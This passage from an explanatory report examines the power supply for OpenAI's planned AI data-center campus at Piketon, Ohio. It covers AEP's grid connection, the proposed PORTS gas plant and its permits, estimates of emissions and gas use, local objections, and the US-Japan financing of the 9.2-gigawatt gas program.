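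The same presentation lists AEP's requests for six customers in the Columbus area, which want a total of 2,812 MW. Four of the six requests include a date, all in 2030, more than two years after the Piketon date. This is consistent with Don Marquis having an unusual amount of spare capacity, although the Columbus customers may simply not need their power sooner.

The project was still at the scoping stage in April. PJM has to check that the project would not cause reliability problems elsewhere before AEP can add it to its local plan. Under Ohio law, new lines at this voltage also generally need approval from the Ohio Power Siting Board, the state body that reviews large power plants and transmission lines.

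### How much computing 800 megawatts would support

OpenAI describes its 8 GW and 4.25 GW figures as IT capacity but doesn't say whether the 800 MW is too. AEP's customer asked for "800 MW of new demand", which means total load at the meter. If both 800 MW figures describe the same stage of the project, the 800 MW has to include cooling and electrical losses.

The table assumes that total load is 1.30 times IT capacity, the ratio that AEP's 10.4 GW contract implies for the whole campus. A standard building has 472 MW of IT capacity.

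| Case | Total load | IT capacity | Standard buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 MW is total load | 800 MW | 617 MW | 1.3 |
| 800 MW is IT capacity | 1,037 MW | 800 MW | 1.7 |
| Two complete buildings | 1,223 MW | 944 MW | 2.0 |

The first case is the most likely. The connection would then support one full building and about a third of the second building. In cool weather, when the cooling equipment needs less electricity, OpenAI could run somewhat more of the second building within the same limit.

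Measured as total load, 800 MW is about 8 percent of the full campus and about 15 percent of the nine buildings in Nvidia's first group, all of which Nvidia expects to open by 2030. The existing grid can get the campus started, but OpenAI needs the new lines to use most of the first group.

### Power plants behind the wires

The plan for the first stage of OpenAI's campus covers power lines but no new power plants. In the 1950s, the government arranged for OVEC to build both coal plants and lines. Unless new plants open in time, existing plants in and around PJM will have to produce more whenever the computers are running.

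At a constant 800 MW, the first stage would use about 7 terawatt-hours a year. Kyger Creek would have to run at 74 percent of its rated output all year to produce as much. The 800 MW is less than half a percent of PJM's peak load, but PJM has to supply it on top of the other demand customers are adding, including 2,812 MW around Columbus. Even if Don Marquis has room for the campus, the region may not have enough power plants to supply all of this new demand.

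The first gas plant for the campus could help. Its developer plans to start operating it in phases from the third quarter of 2028, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*, but the plant does not yet have its permits.

According to the Department of Energy (2026), the project will temporarily cut its electricity use or supply backup power during grid emergencies. If that commitment covers the first stage, PJM would need less capacity for its few most difficult hours. The plants that serve the campus would still burn nearly as much fuel over the year, because such emergencies are rare.

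### Which buildings come first, and when

No public document shows which buildings will use the first 800 MW. In March, the Department of Energy's *Partnership Ensures Affordable Energy, Powers AI Future at Portsmouth Site* (2026) placed the initial phase on 189 acres of the federal property. That was in doubt by June, when *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* (Forster, 2026) reported that SB Energy had not settled on a layout or decided how much of the campus would go on private land. The company's state permit application covered parcels, mostly farmland, north and east of the old plant.

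Later evidence favors the private land. The Permitting Dashboard's *PORTS Technology Campus* (2026), a federal page that tracks the project's permits, covers two data center buildings on about 1,300 acres next to the federal property. This matches the 800 MW, which would partly fill two buildings. AEP's plan narrows the location a little further, because the lengths of the new lines put the customer's connection within about two miles of Don Marquis.

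The published dates for first power differ. AEP's customer wanted service by December 2027, and in March AEP gave PJM a projected ready date of December 31, 2027, for Monza. Data Center Frontier reported a 2028 target for the first 800 MW that same month, and OpenAI also gave 2028 as the target in August. In its March announcement, AEP expected power to begin flowing to the site in 2029, but that announcement was about the new 765-kV lines, so the later date probably refers to them.

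The Department of Energy reported in March that the project had already secured high-voltage equipment, which can take years to arrive, but did not say which substations the equipment was for. If some of it is for Monza, AEP's date is easier to believe.

The buildings may take longer than the grid connection. Data Center Frontier reported that in July the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency found SB Energy's water quality application incomplete and asked for more information on wetlands, endangered species and alternatives to the plan. The Army Corps of Engineers later got more time for its own review, moving the federal target date from late December 2026 to January 29, 2027. If the Corps grants the permit on that date, SB Energy will have 23 months to finish the first buildings before the end of 2028. AEP plans to have Monza ready a year before the end of 2028.

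## The first gas plant, PORTS Energy Center

The PORTS Energy Center is the campus's only gas plant to have reached the permit stage. Its developer, Portsmouth Gas DevCo, plans to start construction in the first quarter of 2027 and bring turbines into service in stages from the third quarter of 2028. Ohio regulators were still considering the project on November 19, 2026, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio* (2026).

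### Site and size

Portsmouth Gas DevCo is presumably the SoftBank affiliate, separate from SB Energy, that is developing the campus's gas plants. But SB Energy staff presented the plant in July at an open house in Waverly, the county seat. More than 100 residents came, according to Inside Climate News' *The Coming Out Party for the Country’s Largest Gas Power Plant*. A map there showed the gas plant just south of the former enrichment plant.

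The plant would cover 770 acres, far more than its output requires. Fairfield Energy Center, a 1,350 MW gas plant in central Ohio, will share 122 acres with a large battery, according to Pickerington Online's *OPSB Approves Natural Gas Power Plant in Millersport* (2026). The 800 MW Ashville Energy Center will occupy 110 acres, according to J News Network's *State approves 800 MW gas plant to power Ashville data center campus* (2026). At those densities, 770 acres could hold between 5.6 and 8.5 GW, so the site probably has room for much of the gas capacity that SoftBank wants to add later. Oil & Gas Watch lists 1,501 acres, with nearly 14 acres of wetlands, but that figure covers the whole "complex" and probably includes data centers.

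Published sizes for the first plant range from 1.7 to 2 GW. The developer gave 2,000 MW at the open house, and Data Center Frontier reported "up to approximately 2 GW" in August. Salley found a maximum of 1.77 GW in Ohio Environmental Protection Agency (Ohio EPA) records from September and October. Oil & Gas Watch's 1.7 GW is probably the 1.77 GW figure with the last digit dropped.

The developer may have trimmed the design over the summer, or the two figures may describe the same machines under different conditions. Gas turbines produce more power in cold weather because cold air is denser, so more of it flows through the turbine. For example, EPA's *Clean Energy Future*, an entry on a plant at Lordstown, Ohio, lists 962 MW as "gross winter output". The same plant would produce less on a hot day, and its own pumps and fans would use some of that output. The 1.77 GW figure is the better one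 for PORTS because it is more recent and comes from regulatory records.

### How the two types of unit work

A gas turbine draws in air and compresses it. Burners mix natural gas into the compressed air and ignite it. The hot gas expands through rows of blades and turns a shaft, which drives both the compressor and an electric generator. In a simple-cycle unit, the exhaust leaves through a stack at several hundred degrees Celsius, carrying away most of the fuel's energy. A typical unit converts about 35 percent of the fuel's energy into electricity.

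A combined-cycle unit uses the gas turbine's hot exhaust to generate more electricity. The exhaust passes over tubes of water in a large boiler and produces steam, which turns a second turbine. That turbine either drives its own generator or shares a shaft and generator with the gas turbine. A condenser cools the steam back into water, and pumps return it to the boiler. For every 100 units of energy in the fuel, the gas turbine might produce 35 units of electricity and the steam turbine another 20, so the whole unit would be 55 percent efficient.

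An older proposal for the same site used nearly the same efficiency. PORTSfuture (2019), an Ohio University project on reusing the enrichment site, calculated the fuel needs of a 1,000 MW combined-cycle plant there. It assumed that the plant would burn 6,500 kilojoules of gas for each kilowatt-hour. A kilowatt-hour contains 3,600 kilojoules, which gives

3,600 ÷ 6,500 ≈ 55 percent.

CPV, a power company that wants to build a combined-cycle plant in Fayette County, Ohio, says such plants are up to 30 to 40 percent more efficient than simple-cycle and older plants. That is a smaller gain than going from 35 to 55 percent efficiency, but it is consistent with a comparison to the best large gas turbines, which reach about 40 percent efficiency on their own.

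The posters at the PORTS open house listed three GE Vernova turbines. The LM2500 is a small turbine derived from a jet engine and can change its output quickly. The 6F is larger, and the 7HA.02 is the largest and most efficient of the three. At PORTS, the 7HA.02 would be part of a combined-cycle system. Homer City, a converted coal plant site in Pennsylvania, will use seven 7HA.02 turbines for most of its 4.5 GW, so each turbine, together with its steam equipment, should supply around 600 MW.

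### Why start with simple-cycle units

Simple-cycle units are much quicker to build than combined-cycle units. Small turbines like the LM2500 leave the factory largely assembled, and crews can set them on foundations and connect them one at a time. A combined-cycle unit also needs a boiler several stories high, a steam turbine, a condenser and a lot of piping that workers must weld on site. OpenAI pays no rent until a building is ready, so a few hundred megawatts in 2028 could be worth more to the project than a larger, more efficient plant in 2030.

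The small turbines would still be useful after the large ones started running. AI computers can raise or lower their power demand faster than a large steam system can follow, and the small turbines can respond quickly enough to make up part of the difference. They can also start within minutes if a larger unit fails.

A simple-cycle plant at 35 percent efficiency burns nearly 60 percent more gas per kilowatt-hour than a combined-cycle plant at 55 percent, and emits correspondingly more carbon dioxide. Running simple-cycle units around the clock for a data center is therefore expensive, so the developer has a reason to move the steady load to combined-cycle units as soon as it can.

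Either type requires turbines, which are in short supply. In the spring, SB Energy's co-chief executive Rich Hossfeld said the company had reserved delivery slots, according to New Project Media's *Details emerge on CPV, SB Energy plants in Ohio*. Inside Climate News later reported that SB Energy had ordered turbines from GE Vernova and expected them in time for 2028. This seems to conflict with SB Energy's later share-sale filing, in which the company described the gas plants as having no contracts. The turbine order may be little more than a reservation, or SB Energy may have meant other kinds of contract.

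### The siting certificate

A power plant of this size needs a certificate from the Ohio Power Siting Board. The board's spokesman, Matt Butler, told New Project Media that there was consensus at the board that state authority still applied even if part of the project was on federal land.

Developers can ask the board's staff for a preliminary conference, and they must hold a public meeting before they file, according to Lightsource bp's *Ohio Power Siting Board Standard Application Process*. The Ohio Revised Code's *Section 4906.06 Certificate application* (2025) requires the application to describe the plant and its location, summarize studies of its environmental impact, and explain why the plant is needed and why the site is the best one. The staff then investigates the proposal, and the board votes after taking public comments and evidence.

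The July open house appears to have been the required public meeting. In the spring, Butler said SB Energy had not filed for any approvals, and in August Data Center Frontier reported that the plant still needed its certificate. On November 19, Oil & Gas Watch described the project as under consideration, and the board approved the Fairfield and Ashville plants the same day.

Those two cases and a third from August give an idea of how long the board takes.

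| Plant | Rated output | Public process under way | Board approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chestnut Run | 1,300 MW | April 2026 or earlier | August 20, 2026 |
| Ashville | 800 MW | April 1, 2026 | November 19, 2026 |
| Fairfield | 1,350 MW | April 2026 or earlier | November 19, 2026 |
| PORTS Energy Center | 1,770 MW | July 2026 | Pending |

The Ashville dates are the most precise. Scioto Post's *PowerConneX Schedules Public Meeting for Proposed Ashville Energy Center* announced that the first meeting would be on April 1, and the board approved the plant 232 days after that date. If the board approves PORTS the same number of days after its open house, the developer will have its certificate in February or March 2027, just in time for its planned start of construction.

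PORTS could easily take longer. The Fairfield and Ashville plants will not connect to the grid, but Salley found that the plans for Pike County include high-voltage transmission connections. Chestnut Run is a closer comparison in that respect. Marcellus Drilling News' *Ohio OKs First Non-Data-Center Gas Plant Since 2019 in Carroll Co* (2026) describes it as a $2 billion plant that is not dedicated to a data center, and the board approved it about four months after the outlet first reported on it.

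### The air permit

The developer separately needs an Ohio EPA permit-to-install, which limits what the plant can emit. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association notes in *Permit Hearing Broadens Ohio Data Center Debate* (2026) that a similar data center plant in northwest Ohio needed this permit before construction could proceed. Federal rules usually also require the best available pollution controls for a large new gas plant, and computer modeling of how its emissions will affect local air.

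The agency normally publishes a draft permit and takes comments before it makes a final decision. The Fairfield plant was at that stage in November. Miller (2026) reported in *Millersport area residents tell the EPA to reject application* that residents at a hearing on November 10 asked the agency to reject the application or attach conditions. The Siting Board approved the plant nine days later. The two approvals are separate, so PORTS could receive its siting certificate and still have to wait for its air permit.

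PORTS appears to be at an earlier stage than Fairfield. The Homer City plant's air permit is a rough guide to the timing, since that plant is in Pennsylvania. Pennsylvania's Department of Environmental Protection received the application on April 4, 2025, and published its responses to comments in November, about seven months later. If Portsmouth Gas DevCo applied in September or October 2026 and Ohio also took seven months, the company would have a decision in April or May 2027, after the quarter in which it wants to begin building.

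### The 33-mile pipeline

The plant also needs gas. Salley found a 33-mile pipeline in the autumn records, but it was still only a proposal. The Siting Board generally reviews large gas pipelines that stay within Ohio, while a federal commission reviews interstate ones.

PORTSfuture calculated that a 1 GW combined-cycle plant running at 90 percent of capacity would need about 51 billion cubic feet of gas a year. A 1.77 GW plant of the same type would need 91 billion, or about 144 billion if all its units were simple-cycle. The developer will have to size the pipeline for the less efficient simple-cycle units if it wants to run all the units at once, and for later plants if the same line will supply them.

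The line should take less time to build than the plant. ENR, a construction trade magazine, reported that a 30-mile line for a data center campus in West Virginia would cost $250 million and take from April to the end of 2026 to build. At the same cost per mile, the Ohio line would cost about $275 million. Another gas company, Williams, is building a 20-mile pipeline and two gas plants for Meta in New Albany, Ohio. Fortune (2026) reported that Williams planned to bring them into service late in 2026.

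If construction takes nine months, the PORTS pipeline crews could start as late as autumn 2027 and still finish before the third quarter of 2028. They would first need an approved route and rights to cross the land. A delay at one property could hold up the whole pipeline, and the turbines cannot run on it until it is complete.

### Whether the schedule is realistic

The developer's plan allows 15 to 21 months from the start of construction to first commercial operation. Small simple-cycle units could be ready in that time if the turbines, permits and gas arrive on schedule. That schedule is much too short for a typical combined-cycle plant. CPV expects to take about three and a half years to build its 1,450 MW Fayette County plant, from the second quarter of 2028 to the fourth quarter of 2031. A combined-cycle unit at PORTS that took as long would open in the second half of 2030.

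Homer City, a Pennsylvania project that uses the same large turbine model as PORTS, is on a faster schedule, but its dates have already slipped. When the developer announced the project in April 2025, it expected to start construction that year and produce power in 2027, according to TribLive. By March 2026 it expected first power in early 2028 and completion by 2029. Axios (2026) reported that about 1,200 people were then working on the site and that there would be 3,500 within a year. Even if Homer City meets its new dates, it will have taken more than two years to produce its first power.

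The PORTS schedule has slipped slightly too. Hossfeld said in the spring that work on the first power plants would begin in 2026, but by August the planned start was early 2027. The Ohio plant will need about 5,000 skilled construction workers and 400 planning and construction staff, according to a poster at the open house, while SB Energy's contractors compete for some of the same people to build data centers next door.

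In late 2028, therefore, a group of small turbines will most plausibly be supplying part of the 1.77 GW. This would not necessarily delay the first data centers, because AEP's existing network can supply their 800 MW. The combined-cycle units matter more for the buildings that follow in 2029 and 2030.

### Checking the greenhouse gas figure

The first plant could emit more than 9 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, comparable to the emissions of 1.9 million cars and trucks, according to Oil & Gas Watch, a project of the advocacy group Environmental Integrity Project. Oil & Gas Watch does not give a source for the estimate, but developers calculate such annual totals for air permit applications.

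Two numbers are enough to check it: how much electricity the plant could produce in a year, and how much carbon dioxide it would emit for each megawatt-hour. At 1,770 MW, running every hour, the plant would produce

1,770 MW × 8,760 hours ≈ 15.5 million megawatt-hours.

Burning natural gas releases about 0.2 US tons of carbon dioxide for each megawatt-hour of heat. Dividing by the plant's efficiency gives the emissions for each megawatt-hour of electricity, so a plant made up only of simple-cycle units would emit

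15.5 million × 0.2 ÷ 0.35 ≈ 8.9 million tons.

The table repeats the calculation for each published size and for both types of unit.

| Rated output | All combined-cycle, 55% efficient | All simple-cycle, 35% efficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1.70 GW | 5.4 million tons | 8.5 million tons |
| 1.77 GW | 5.6 million tons | 8.9 million tons |
| 2.00 GW | 6.4 million tons | 10.0 million tons |

Oil & Gas Watch's figure is plausible only if the plant runs all year at roughly simple-cycle efficiency. A 1.77 GW plant that relied mainly on 7HA.02 turbines in combined cycle would emit closer to 6 million tons. Most of the first plant may therefore consist of simple-cycle units. The developer may also have applied to install spare turbines and included their emissions in the total. A 2 GW plant would reach 9 million tons if about 70 percent of its capacity were simple-cycle.

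Other estimates from environmental groups are also close to the simple-cycle rate of about 5 million tons a year per gigawatt. Environmental Integrity Project's *The Power Behind AI* (2026) counts at least 74 gas plants planned for US data centers, with 143 GW of capacity and nearly 662 million tons of annual emissions, or 4.6 million tons per gigawatt. Save Ohio Parks, in Columbus Free Press' *Testimony and Commenting Workshop* (2026), puts 14.5 GW of Ohio data center plants, including the full program at Piketon, at 84.3 million tons, or 5.8 million tons per gigawatt. That total is probably too high even as a maximum, because it would require every plant to run nonstop at an average efficiency of only 30 percent.

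### A maximum is not a forecast

Air permits state the most a plant may emit. Regulators generally have the developer assume that every unit runs at full output all year, unless the permit restricts its hours, because the limits have to protect people even in the worst year. Developers also want some room below the limit, since exceeding it is a violation.

Actual emissions can be far below permitted levels for pollutants that equipment removes from the exhaust. An environmental program manager for Tenaska, which runs a gas plant of about 940 MW in Pennsylvania, told a hearing that the plant's monitored emissions were less than a third of what its permit allows. TribLive reported that the plant had been running at about 90 percent of capacity for three years. Ordinary gas plants don't remove carbon dioxide, so a plant that burns 90 percent of its maximum fuel emits about 90 percent of its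 maximum carbon dioxide.

Greenhouse gas emissions at PORTS will depend on which turbines run and for how long. If the plant supplied only the campus's first 800 MW around the clock, it would emit about 2.5 million tons a year with combined-cycle units or 4 million with simple-cycle ones. Emissions would be higher if the plant also sold power to the grid, and could approach their maximum once later data centers needed its full output.

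Oil & Gas Watch puts the plant's emissions of other pollutants at nearly 2,400 tons a year. These are "criteria" pollutants, the common ones for which the US government sets air quality standards, including substances that form smog and soot. Nitrogen oxides help form ground-level ozone, which irritates the lungs. Fine particles can pass deep into the lungs and raise the risk of heart and lung disease.

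Oil & Gas Watch's estimate of 2,400 tons seems to account for modern pollution controls already, judging by another plant's permit. The US EPA lists a combined-cycle plant whose permit allows 3.38 million tons of greenhouse gases and a combined total of about 800 tons of carbon monoxide, nitrogen oxides, particles, sulfur dioxide and organic compounds. That is about 235 tons of these pollutants per million tons of greenhouse gases, compared with an estimated 267 at PORTS. The listed plant has burners designed to form less nitrogen oxide, a catalyst that uses ammonia to break down much of what remains, and a second catalyst for carbon monoxide. Without similar equipment, PORTS would probably emit several times the estimated 2,400 tons.

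### Objections and replies

People near Piketon have raised fewer objections than residents around many other data center projects. Inside Climate News found no sign of organized opposition at the open house. Gina Doyle, a retired health care worker who lives about three miles away and opposes the project, said there were almost no outspoken local opponents. She thought this was because people were loyal to the enrichment plant, where almost everyone in the area had worked or knew someone who had. Terri Slater, from neighboring Jackson, said the region was so poor that people would accept projects others regard as a blight.

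Doyle and others worry mainly about adding pollution to a place that has already had a great deal of it. Vina Colley, a former electrician at the enrichment plant who attributes several serious illnesses to her work there, wants the government to clean up the site and help those it harmed before construction begins. The Post's *Health concerns arise from upcoming Piketon gas plant, data center* also quotes Paul Mobley, a former engineer, who expects the gas plant to use water from the Scioto River and fears that contaminants from the old plant have reached the river through local creeks.

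SoftBank's head of communications, Ally Copple, replied that the Department of Energy is leading the cleanup and that SB Energy has committed to pay to speed it up. Anthony Chenault, an EPA information officer, said a new water treatment plant should be operating soon. Neither reply addressed what the gas plant would add to the air. They also did not meet Colley's main demand, because SoftBank still planned to begin construction in 2026, long before the cleanup ends.

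Local cancer rates are high, but sources disagree about how high. The Post cites a 2022 study by the epidemiologist Joseph Mangano that found Pike County had the highest cancer incidence of any Ohio county and attributed it to the enrichment plant. Oil & Gas Watch, citing the state health department, ranks the area ninth. The two rankings may be based on different years or methods. County rates cannot separate the enrichment plant's effect from the effects of smoking, occupation or access to doctors. The high rates still give regulators a reason to look closely at new pollution, particularly since about 54 percent of the people within three miles have low incomes.

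SB Energy promotes the project mainly as a source of jobs. Karl Brutsaert, who leads development for the company, told residents that the project would bring back work the area lost when enrichment stopped. The gas plant itself would employ only about 110 people once running. Tony Montgomery, a county commissioner, said the county was trying to avoid being left with useless buildings if the project failed, but he thought the jobs and investment outweighed the concerns. Dennis and Deborah Hopkins, who would see the plant from their front windows, turned down an offer for their home from a company connected to the project.

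Statewide groups also object to the approval process. Save Ohio Parks complains that the state approved some data center gas plants without public notice or a hearing. Canary Media's *Ohio OKs gas plant for data centers despite local voter backlash* reports that the Ashville decision drew similar criticism because local objections have stopped renewable energy projects in Ohio. When the state announced the Fairfield and Ashville approvals, it noted that the Siting Board has authority over the power plants but not the data centers they serve. Residents who object to the PORTS data centers themselves would therefore have to take that complaint elsewhere.

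## The full plan for 9.2 gigawatts of gas power

PORTS Energy Center is the first part of a group of gas plants that would together produce 9.2 GW. Japan has agreed to finance the plants, and the US government would reportedly own them. By early December 2026 the developer had not begun building any of them.

### The trade deal behind the money

The money comes from a tariff agreement. In July 2025 Japan pledged up to $550 billion for projects in the United States, about 12 percent of Japan's yearly economic output. In return, the United States set a 15 percent tariff on most Japanese goods instead of the 25 percent President Trump had threatened. The two governments signed a memorandum that September to put the pledge into effect (Power Magazine, *SB Energy Tapped for Proposed 9.2‑GW Ohio Gas Power Plant*).

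On February 17, 2026, the U.S. Department of Commerce named the first three projects, worth a combined $36 billion. The Ohio gas plants, which it called the Portsmouth Powered Land Project, made up $33 billion of that. The other two were an oil export terminal in Texas and a factory in Georgia that makes industrial diamond grit.

The plan was at a very early stage. PJM told Power Magazine that it had not known about the project before the announcement, and local officials reportedly had no information about where the plants would go. A month later, the Department of Energy linked the plants to the Piketon campus and put the Japanese funding at $33.3 billion.

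### Who would own the plants and how Japan would get its money back

Under the memorandum, a US committee led by the commerce secretary recommends projects and the president chooses among them. The United States then sets up and controls a special-purpose vehicle, a company that exists only to hold one project. Japan has at least 45 business days to decide whether to provide the money, typically through loans backed by its state-owned export bank or export insurer. If it refuses, the United States can raise tariffs on Japanese goods and take a larger share of the profits.

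The plan for the Ohio plants broadly fits this arrangement. Heatmap reported in August that the Department of Energy would build and own them. A government-controlled company would most likely hold the plants while SoftBank's affiliate developed them. Neither government has published the ownership documents, and other projects under the same agreement may work differently. *Details emerge about US-Japan deal's massive gas, nuclear AI projects* (Marshall and Camacho, 2026) describes $33 billion of gas plants in Texas and Pennsylvania that the energy company NextEra would build and the two countries would own jointly.

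Ownership of the plants could matter to Pike County because local governments generally cannot tax federal property. Ownership does not settle who will operate the plants. The Commerce Department originally named SB Energy as the operator, but the company has since told investors that it does not expect to run them.

Japan gets half of each project's cash flow until it has recovered its money with interest. After that, the United States gets 90 percent. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis concluded that Japan is essentially making a loan, according to Inside Climate News' *A Massive, Trump-Backed Power Plant May Be Too Big to Succeed*.

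The even split makes repayment slow or electricity expensive. Suppose Japan lends the full $33.3 billion at 5 percent interest and wants it back over 20 years. An ordinary loan on those terms would cost about $2.67 billion a year. Because Japan receives only half of the cash, the plants would have to earn twice that, or $5.34 billion, after paying for fuel and operations. Running at 90 percent of their rated output, they would produce about 72.5 million megawatt-hours a year, so they would need to earn

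$5.34 billion ÷ 72.5 million megawatt-hours ≈ $74 per megawatt-hour.

The electricity price would also have to cover fuel and operating costs. It could be lower if Japan accepted a longer repayment period or a lower interest rate, but neither government has published those terms for Ohio.

There is also no public contract for selling the power. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* describes plants that connect to the local grid and supply the data centers, and SB Energy has promised to make any excess generation available to other customers. The owner could sell to the campus under a long-term contract, sell into PJM's market, or do both. A long-term contract would make Japan's repayment more predictable but also make it depend on OpenAI's ability to pay.

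### What the parties have signed

SoftBank has gathered a group of possible suppliers and lenders. SoftBank Group's *Launch of the “Portsmouth Consortium”* (2026) lists 21 members, including SoftBank. Seven are banks, among them MUFG, Mizuho, J.P. Morgan and Goldman Sachs. The others include the turbine maker GE Vernova, the construction firms Bechtel and Kiewit, the pipeline company Kinder Morgan, and Japanese electrical manufacturers such as Hitachi and Toshiba.

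These companies have "expressed their intention to participate", which commits them to very little. SoftBank's announcement doesn't specify any orders, loan amounts or division of work. Most of the companies had also been named before. In October 2025, the two governments issued the *Joint Fact Sheet for Japan-U.S. Investment* (Japan's Ministry of Finance, 2025), a list of possible investments in which they "welcome the interest" of companies from both countries. Of the consortium's 14 members that are not banks, 13 appear among the possible projects that Power Magazine lists under the trade deal.

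The status of the Japanese money is less clear. SB Energy wrote in *Portsmouth Data Center*, its notice to federal permitting officials, that the Commerce Department had "awarded funding" to the gas plants. A Department of Energy spokesperson told Inside Climate News in the spring that the government already had the first portion. But around September 1, SB Energy told investors that the plants had not been financed. These statements can all be true if Japan has paid for early work and the main construction loans are still to come. The size of the first payment is not public.

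| Part of the program | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| US-Japan memorandum | Signed in September 2025 |
| Japanese funding of $33.3 billion | Announced, with a first portion reportedly paid |
| US government ownership | Reported, without published documents |
| Suppliers and banks | Statements of intent |
| Gas turbines | Reserved, according to SB Energy |
| PJM study of the project | Agreement signed and filed in October |
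| Sale of the electricity | No public contract |
| Permits for the first plant, 1.77 GW | Pending |
| Permits for the remaining 7.4 GW | No known applications |

The federal environmental review may not cover the whole program. In June the Permitting Council (2026), which coordinates federal permits, announced fast-track coverage for the data center and "new power generation". Heatmap found that the government was preparing an environmental assessment, which is shorter than the full impact statement that large projects often require. The federal project page now describes only two data center buildings, so the later gas plants may need a separate review.

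Politics is another risk. Ric O'Connell, who runs GridLab, a nonprofit that advises on electricity grids, told Inside Climate News that he expects the government to shrink or cancel the plant once Trump leaves office. Gregory Auclair of the Peterson Institute for International Economics also thought a new administration might change course. But he noted that Japan has to pay before Trump's term ends in January 2029, which makes it more likely to keep its promise, and that Japan wants to protect its security relationship with the United States.

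Lenders normally release construction money as work proceeds, but even on the developer's schedule, only the first units would be running by the January 2029 deadline. Japan would have to pay for most of the program years in advance or keep paying after the deadline.

### Why the total is 9.2, 10 or 10.2 gigawatts

The 9.2 GW figure covers the plants in the trade deal. The Department of Energy says SoftBank and SB Energy have committed to build 10 GW of generation, including "at least 9.2 GW" from gas. At the July open house, a company official told Inside Climate News that SB Energy would arrange the other 800 MW.

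The official did not say what kind of plant that would be. Gas is more likely than solar or batteries, although SB Energy's experience is in those. The open-house materials showed the gas plant itself growing to 10,000 MW, and PJM's description of the project includes about 10.2 GW of gas-fired generation, as Howland reported in October.

The 10.2 GW figure probably includes extra plants, because SB Energy said it would add 800 MW. The remaining 0.2 GW could come from rounding or from a more detailed equipment list. Alternatively, 9.2 and 10.2 GW may give the output of nearly the same machines in different weather. The ratio between them is 0.90, close to the 0.89 between the two published sizes of the first plant, 1.77 and 2 GW, but this explanation would not account for the added 800 MW.

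Japan's money covers only the 9.2 GW. At the same cost per kilowatt, another 0.8 to 1.0 GW would cost $2.9 billion to $3.6 billion. SB Energy has not announced who would pay for it.

### An expensive set of plants

The Japanese funding works out to

$33.3 billion ÷ 9.2 million kilowatts ≈ $3,620 per kilowatt.

O'Connell calculated nearly the same figure, $3,586, from the rounded price of $33 billion. He said this was two to three times what a combined-cycle plant cost two years earlier, which implies an earlier cost of about $1,200 to $1,800.

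| Plant or estimate | Cost per kilowatt |
|---|---|
| Combined-cycle plant in 2024, implied by O'Connell | $1,200 to $1,800 |
| Chestnut Run, Ohio, approved in 2026 | $1,540 |
| New gas plant in 2025, according to NextEra's chief executive | About $2,400 |
| Ohio program under the trade deal | $3,620 |

Chestnut Run's developer may have secured its turbines before prices rose, so the NextEra figure is a better guide to recent costs. At $2,400 per kilowatt, 9.2 GW would cost $22 billion, or $11 billion less than the Ohio program. The proposed 33-mile pipeline should cost about $275 million, which would explain little of the difference. The budget might also include a longer pipeline, interest during construction, or a large allowance for overruns. The Department of Energy has not published a breakdown.

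O'Connell argues that the plants make no economic sense because existing plants, wind, solar and batteries can all supply cheaper electricity. But time may matter more to the developers than the price of a power plant. Once all 17 buildings are in service, SB Energy stands to collect roughly $19.5 billion a year in rent. If paying an extra $11 billion for power plants brought that income forward by a year, the SoftBank group could come out ahead, though this argument is weaker if the expensive plants are also late.

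### Whether GE Vernova can deliver the turbines

PJM agreed to study the project and filed the agreement in October with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate power grids and gas pipelines. The filing lists 77 turbines, all from GE Vernova, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *SoftBank Ohio Gas Plants Get Express Lane Around PJM's Clogged Queue* (2026).

This differs from earlier accounts. *Trump*, a report on the trade deal by the radio station Power 107, says that in February the Commerce Department expected Hitachi and Toshiba to provide gas turbines and grid equipment. Toshiba could still take part in the project, because it makes steam turbines and generators. In the spring, an SB Energy spokesperson said SoftBank had reserved enough turbines from "multiple sources including GE Vernova".

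The 77 turbines total 10.2 GW, an average of 132 MW each. This is far below the roughly 600 MW that a 7HA.02 supplies with its steam equipment, so most of the turbines must be small. If all the small ones were LM2500s of about 35 MW, the program would have about 13 large turbines, and combined-cycle units would provide roughly 80 percent of the output. If they were all 6Fs of about 90 MW, it would have only six large turbines, and the combined-cycle share would be roughly 40 percent, or higher if the 6Fs also had steam equipment.

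In *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*, Martucci (2026) reported in July that the company was already taking reservations for turbines to be delivered in 2031. A developer that reserved turbines then would get them too late for the nine buildings Nvidia expects to open by 2030, which need up to 5.5 GW. The first plant would supply 1.77 GW of that, leaving about 3.7 GW, or six large combined-cycle units. If each took three and a half years to build, as CPV expects for its Ohio plant, work on all six would have to start by the middle of 2027.

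SoftBank's reservations are therefore valuable, but weaker evidence than firm orders. A reservation usually holds a place in the factory's schedule in return for a deposit, and the buyer commits to the full price later. Neither SoftBank nor GE Vernova has published delivery dates for the 77 machines.

Other power companies are also securing turbines in bulk. *AEP secures 13 GW of gas turbines* (Howland, 2026) reported that AEP had options for another 10 GW. Its chief executive, Bill Fehrman, called turbines "a scarce resource" that would become more valuable. *PPL-Blackstone joint venture secures 5 GW of gas turbines for data centers* (Howland, 2026) reported that the utility PPL and the investment firm Blackstone had secured theirs for data centers in Pennsylvania. While turbines are scarce, reserving them is fairly low-risk, because a developer that no longer needs them can probably find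 another buyer. SoftBank could reasonably reserve enough for the whole program before deciding how much of it to build.

### How much gas the plants would burn

At full output, 9.2 GW of plants would produce 220.8 million kilowatt-hours a day. At the combined-cycle rate used for the first plant, 6,500 kilojoules of fuel per kilowatt-hour, and with roughly 1,000 kilojoules in a cubic foot of gas, each kilowatt-hour takes about 6.5 cubic feet:

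220.8 million × 6.5 ≈ 1.4 billion cubic feet a day.

Timothy Fox of the research firm ClearView Energy Partners gave Inside Climate News a similar estimate of 1.2 billion cubic feet a day for plants running 90 percent of the time. Ohio produced 5.9 billion cubic feet a day in 2024. The plants would use almost a quarter of that even if every unit were combined-cycle, and the turbine list suggests that many won't be.

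The table shows gas use at full output, which determines how large the pipeline must be, and annual carbon dioxide emissions at 90 percent of full output. It uses the same efficiencies as for the first plant, 55 percent for combined-cycle units and 35 percent for simple-cycle ones.

| Share of output from combined-cycle units | Gas per day at full output | Share of Ohio's 2024 production | Carbon dioxide per year |
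|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4 billion cubic feet | 24% | 26 million tons |
| 80% | 1.6 billion cubic feet | 27% | 29 million tons |
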